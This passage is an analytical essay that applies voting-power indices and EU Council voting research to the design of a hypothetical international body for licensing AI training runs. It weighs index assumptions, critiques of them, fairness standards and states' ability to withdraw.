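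The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any party could object to giving the EU 27 votes. The objection might achieve little. Under the draft, if the EU doesn't get those votes, the Commission should propose that the member states join the convention alongside the EU. The other parties would then face 27 more European governments, which would presumably still have to take a common position wherever only the EU has legal authority.

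In a worldwide licensing body, the EU's population would count in full whether it joined as one member or as separate states, so the dispute would be over how many members it counts as. The effect is easiest to calculate with weights based on computing power, because the United States then meets the 65% threshold alone, and a proposal it supports passes if enough members vote for it. The table compares the EU in the worldwide body with the three small states in the seven-member body.

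| How the group joins | Three small states, combined index | EU, combined index |
|---|---|---|
| As separate members | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| As one member with one vote | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| As one member with all its votes | 13.3% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the EU is pivotal when 80 to 106 other members, including the United States, come before it, because its 27 votes then bring the total to at least 107.

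The EU as a whole has the most power when it casts its 27 votes as a bloc, but most of its members would lose influence. They would first have to agree on a common position, normally by the Council's double majority. Each government's influence can be roughly estimated by multiplying its index in the Council by the EU's 9.1%. Germany would have about 1.6%, compared with 0.29% as a separate member. Malta would have less than 0.08%, about a quarter of what it would have as a separate member. By this estimate, only the seven most populous EU states gain from voting as a bloc, and the other twenty would have more influence with their own seats.

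## Does the index say how states would really vote?

The Shapley–Shubik index treats every order in which states could come to support a proposal as equally likely. In the calculations for a worldwide body, the United States is therefore as likely to side with Tuvalu as with the United Kingdom, which is not how real governments vote. Critics have argued since the 1990s that this assumption makes power indices misleading, while defenders reply that a voting rule has to outlast current alliances.

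### Two models of voting

In 1977 Philip Straffin showed that the two best-known indices correspond to different assumptions about how members vote. *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* (Leech, 1989) sets out the derivation. In this derivation, each government votes yes with some probability, and its power is the chance that the others split so that its vote decides the result.

- **Independence:** each government has its own probability, unrelated to anyone else's and 50% on average. Every coalition is then equally likely, and a member's chance of deciding is its Banzhaf index.
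- **Homogeneity:** all governments share one probability p, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A member's chance of deciding is then its Shapley–Shubik index.

In the seven-member body with k = 4 and q = 65%, each of the five lighter states is pivotal in four coalitions. If all states have the same probability p of voting yes, a lighter state's chance of deciding the vote is 4p³(1 − p)³. A large state is pivotal in the 26 coalitions that include the other large state and at least two lighter ones, so its chance of deciding the vote is p × [1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴].

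| Chance that each government votes yes | Each large state decides | Each medium or small state decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% (Banzhaf) | 40.6% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 79.5% | 1.6% |
| Average over all values (Shapley–Shubik) | 42.9% | 2.9% |

A light state's vote matters mainly when opinion is evenly divided. If nearly everyone is in favour, more than enough members vote yes, and only a large state's veto can change the result. The Banzhaf index assumes an even division on every proposal, so it gives the light states a larger share of the power. Scaled to add up to 100%, it gives the five of them 27.8%, compared with 14.3% under Shapley–Shubik.

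The gap is much wider in a large body. With 193 members, the EU's thresholds and votes weighted by computing power, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the United States 45.1% and every other state 0.29%, a ratio of more than 150 to 1. Under independence, the United States decides about 8.5% of votes and any other state about 1.1%, a ratio of less than 8 to 1. If each government is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, the yes votes cluster around 96 and seldom reach the required 107, so American support is rarely enough. About 4% of proposals pass under independence, compared with 35% under homogeneity. The decisiveness index counts all coalitions equally, which amounts to assuming independence, so it may make a large body look more paralysed than it would be.

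Leech points out that the Banzhaf index needs the weaker assumption that governments act independently and, on average, lean neither way. Some can be firmly committed and others undecided. Petróczy and Csató nevertheless chose Shapley–Shubik for the EU, because support from some governments makes support from others more likely.

In *The voting power approach*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) defend independence by pointing out that twenty voters can split evenly in 184,756 ways but can all vote yes in only one. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would therefore be foolish to bet on both results at the same odds, yet homogeneity gives each a 1 in 21 chance. But governments voting on a training run would have the same test results and the same news of accidents, which would tend to push them in the same direction. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, which would almost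 never happen if each vote were a coin toss. Homogeneity thus seems the better starting point for judgments of danger. It suits disputes over who receives chips or revenue less well, since one government's gain there is often another's loss.

### The case against ignoring preferences

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, reject both models because neither takes account of what governments want. They imagine a council of seven members with one vote each, where a decision needs five votes. The members are numbered 1 to 7, from the one that wants the least European integration to the one that wants the most. There are 21 possible five-member coalitions, and an index counts them all. But a coalition of members 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 makes no sense, because member 5 would also vote for any change that suits both 4 and 6.

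Only three coalitions of five have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Garrett and Tsebelis measure power by how often each member belongs to one of these coalitions. Members 3, 4 and 5 then have 3/15 each, members 2 and 6 have 2/15 each, and members 1 and 7 have 1/15 each. An ordinary index gives every member 1/7. Garrett and Tsebelis thought ordinary indices had exaggerated the power of the United Kingdom, which had as many votes as Germany but was often isolated.

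The effect can be stronger in an AI body. Suppose the two large members of the seven-member body are home to the developers and are always the keenest to license training, followed by the medium states and then the small ones. Support for a licence builds up in that order, so the less keen medium state always casts the fourth and deciding vote. Support for halting a run builds up in the reverse order, and the deciding vote comes from the large state least in favour of the halt. The small states never cast the deciding vote, although the index gives each of them 2.9% in both cases.

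Garrett and Tsebelis also object that indices leave out the power to make proposals. In the earlier example of compute limits, seven governments prefer limits from 10²² to 10²⁸ FLOP, and any change needs five votes. Suppose the limit is now 10²⁸ and only the technical staff, who want it as low as possible, can propose a new one. For five votes, they need the government that prefers 10²⁶. It will accept any limit closer to its own position than 10²⁸ is, measured in powers of ten, so the staff can propose a limit just above 10²⁴ and win. If that government wrote the proposal itself, it would choose 10²⁶, a limit almost a hundred times higher.

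Garrett and Tsebelis describe a similar case from 1989, when the European Parliament wanted stricter emissions standards for small cars than most governments did. Parliament threatened to reject the governments' version unless the Commission adopted its amendments. The Commission did so, and the governments could then change the new text only unanimously. A majority reluctantly accepted it because having no common standard would have thrown the car industry into confusion.

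### Designing a rule before the disputes are known

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that a constitution should ignore such preferences because they change. Britain and Spain may disagree sharply about fishing and largely agree on the next issue. Whoever designs a voting rule should therefore work behind a veil of ignorance, knowing the rule but not who will vote with whom. Researchers can add preferences afterwards and use the index as a benchmark to show how much of a government's influence comes from the rule and how much from its position.

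Leech makes the same case with an example in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (2003). If negotiators allocated votes according to how countries behave, France might get fewer because it tends to vote with Germany, and Britain might get more because it tends not to follow others. That would seem arbitrary, and it would give no guide to how many votes a new member should have. Shapley and Shubik had warned that their index did not describe real politics. They suggested it could serve as a norm, and that departures from it could show, for instance, how strong regional factions were.

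The economist Max Albert renewed the criticism in 2003, arguing that political scientists could safely ignore the theory because evidence could never refute it. Felsenthal and Machover answered that its main purpose is to help design rules, but that it can also make predictions. List (2003) replied to Albert in the same journal, in *The voting power approach*. Garrett and Tsebelis had already raised a more difficult problem in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), which criticised how index users model uncertainty. Even someone who knows nothing about how states will vote has to decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely. In the seven-member body, a small state has a 6.3% chance of deciding the vote if all coalitions are equally likely, but a 2.9% chance if all values of p are.

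The critics have also had to work without knowing states' preferences. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, calculated that in an EU of 25 members, 3.6% of possible coalitions would win under the Treaty of Nice, 22.5% under the draft constitution and 10.1% under the compromise that followed. He explained that nobody could yet know the preferences of states that had never taken part. Negotiators founding an AI body would face the same problem.

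Designers would know something about how states might vote, however. Felsenthal and Machover's argument is strongest where alliances shift from one issue to the next. In an AI body, a few states would be home to the developers and most would have none, and an election would not change that. A designer who ignored this division would ignore one of the few things anyone can predict about the votes. Assuming two fixed camps would be just as risky. The United States and China both have developers but are rivals, and a state without any may want strict limits or cheap access to the newest models.

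It makes sense to compare rules with the index and then test the preferred ones against several voting patterns. One way to do this is to adapt Straffin's approach by giving each group of governments its own shared probability of voting yes. The table shows the results for the seven-member body. In the last row, the two large states are rivals, so when one has a 70% chance of voting yes, the other has a 30% chance.

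| Pattern of voting | Each large state decides | Each lighter state decides | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven independent | 40.6% | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| All seven share one probability | 42.9% | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| Large states share one, lighter states another | 33.3% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Large states opposed, lighter states share one | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.1% |

Rivalry between the large states halves a lighter state's chance of casting the deciding vote, because its vote can change the outcome only when both of them agree. It also halves the number of proposals that pass. The large states' own chances are the same in the last two rows.

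Some findings, such as which groups can block a decision and which members have no power, need no assumption about how states behave. Leech found members with no power in the IMF, where groups of countries elect a shared director. In 2003, Spain had 30,739 votes in its group, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while the other five members, all Central American countries, had between 1,545 and 2,352 each. Any two of the three largest members had a simple majority, so the other five could never affect the result.

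### Models with strategy and blocs

Napel and Widgrén (2009), in *Strategic A Priori Power in the European Union's Codecision Procedure*, tried to answer both objections without assuming known preferences. They modelled the procedure in which the Council and the European Parliament must agree on a law, and placed each minister and member of Parliament at random on a line of possible policies from 0 to 1. If both institutions want to change the existing law in the same direction, they settle on whichever of their positions is closer to the existing law. Suppose the law stands at 0.2 and the Council's pivotal government wants 0.4. If Parliament wants 0.6, the result is 0.4. If Parliament wants 0.3, the result is 0.3, and the government gains nothing from being pivotal in the Council.

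An ordinary index credits the government in both cases. It also credits governments when the two institutions block each other and the old law stays in force. Napel and Widgrén found that these errors roughly cancel for most EU states, so their results were close to the Shapley–Shubik index. They warn that this may be a coincidence and that a different procedure could produce much larger differences from the index. An AI body whose technical staff must also approve decisions would need its own calculation.

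Petróczy and Csató describe a different approach by Kleinowski, who in 2024 dropped the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely and excluded some to reflect the Commission's control over proposals. A 2025 follow-up found that Brexit had substantially increased the seven most populous states' ability to form a blocking coalition.

Like-minded states may also agree to vote as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis thought indices gave absurd results here because they implied that four Mediterranean states in a Council of fifteen would lose power by joining forces. The four had a combined Banzhaf share of about 32% when voting separately, but only 24.7% as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover reply that these are shares of a total that changes when the bloc forms. The bloc would decide 35.5% of votes, while the four states' separate chances of deciding a vote add up to 32.5%. Other states would gain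 influence too, but a government that cares about policy need not mind that, though it should if the vote is about dividing a fixed sum.

### Evidence from the EU budget

Nobody can observe power directly, but the EU budget offers a rough test because governments bargain over who gets the money. In *What determines EU decision making?*, Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) compared each state's share of the budget from 1976 to 2001 with its voting power and its needs. They attributed at least 60% of spending to power, and as much as 90% when they used power measures that allowed for similar preferences and cooperation between governments.

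Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2016), in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012 and found that both power and needs affect how the budget is divided. They measured needs by a state's share of farm production and its relative income. Their preferred measure of power was the nucleolus, a way of dividing a prize that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group. With this measure, power explained less of the budget than earlier studies had found.

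The two measures can differ sharply. In the committee where A has 4 votes, B has 2, C has 1 and a decision needs 5, Shapley–Shubik gives A two-thirds. The nucleolus gives A everything, because A needs only one partner and can choose whichever of B and C asks for less. Zaporozhets and colleagues use an example with the same structure. By the same reasoning, the nucleolus splits the prize in the seven-member body equally between the two large states and leaves the other five with nothing. This matters for small states that hope to trade their votes for a share of AI revenue.

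The budget studies are weak evidence about safety votes because safety votes do not divide money. Budget shares may also reflect old deals. In *The Excess Power Puzzle of the EU Budget*, Widgrén and Kauppi find that single bargains have lasting effects and that France and Spain have gained most from them. All the data predate the Council's double majority.

A prediction about the Council's ability to act was less accurate. In 2001 Felsenthal and Machover calculated that the Nice rules would make it so hard for 27 members to reach decisions that the Council would tend to get stuck. The Council reached 27 members in 2007 and kept passing laws under those rules until 2014. Bargaining seems to have overcome much of the difficulty, which is consistent with Moberg's criticism of such figures.

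### How much power would be fair?

Felsenthal and Machover stress that an index that shows who has power cannot show who ought to have it. The usual starting point for deciding who should have power is that every citizen should have the same influence on the result through their government. The share of power each government should get then depends on how often one person's vote decides a national election, which in turn depends on which of the two models of voting is used.

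If citizens vote independently, one citizen's vote decides the result when the country's other N voters split evenly. The chance of that is about 0.8 divided by the square root of N, or 0.08% for a million voters. Because a citizen's influence falls with the square root of population, a government's power should rise with the square root to give citizens of different countries equal influence. This is Penrose's rule, which measures a government's power with the Banzhaf index.

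If national opinion instead moves together, so that any level of support is equally likely, the chance of an even split among a million voters is only about one in a million. Power should then rise in direct proportion to population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) also assume that opinions within a country are correlated, and their result also favours proportional power. Petróczy and Csató explain that, in this model, a government's chance of having the deciding vote in a large assembly approaches its Shapley–Shubik index.

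| Member | Share by square root | Banzhaf, scaled to 100% | Share of population | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each large state | 26.2% | 36.1% | 36% | 42.9% |
| Each medium state | 14.5% | 5.6% | 11% | 2.9% |
| Each small state | 6.2% | 5.6% | 2% | 2.9% |

By either standard, the large states in the seven-member body have too much power and the medium states have far too little. The small states have slightly too little by Penrose's rule and slightly too much by the other standard. Petróczy and Csató find that twenty of the 27 EU states have a larger share of the power than of the population, but only a quarter of EU citizens live in them.

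The choice of standard matters in a worldwide body. India has nearly 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but Penrose's rule would give it only about 380 times as much power. People in the same country share news, employers and a government, so their opinions about AI probably move together, which favours proportionality. But neither standard accounts for the fact that citizens of a country with frontier developers can also influence training through their own laws, whatever happens in the international body.

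### Customs, payments and departures

Governments do not always follow the written rule. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all permanent members for a substantive Security Council decision, but Felsenthal and Machover (2001) note in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting* that in practice an abstention does not count as a veto. An AI body might likewise come to seek consensus routinely. A small state with a very low index could then hold up a decision for as long as the others were reluctant to call a vote.

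Governments and companies can also pay for votes. Felsenthal and Machover show that an outsider who knows nothing about the other voters can use the Banzhaf measure to calculate what a vote is worth. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion more if the seven-member body approved its training run. Securing a small state's vote raises the chance of approval by about 3.1 percentage points, because that vote decides the result 6.25% of the time and the state would vote yes half the time anyway. The vote is therefore worth about $310 million. If the developer knows that it is exactly one vote short, the same vote is worth up to $10 billion.

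For an AI body, the index's most serious omission is that it ignores members' ability to disobey or leave. At k = 4 and q = 55%, neither large state in the seven-member body has a formal veto, and each has an index of 26.0%. But if either could make a decision useless by withdrawing its data centres, no decision would work without the support of both. The winning coalitions would in effect be the same as under the 65% rule. Each large state's index would rise to 42.9%, and each medium state's would fall from 17.6% to 2.9%.

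The United States, with about 72% of the world's AI computing power, could make that threat under any voting rule. But if it carried out the threat, American inspectors would lose access to Chinese data centres and China would have less reason to respect the limits. Hardware controls like those Aarne and Petrie describe could make disobedience harder. A small state without chips can't make a comparable threat, so its influence depends much more on other states following the rules.
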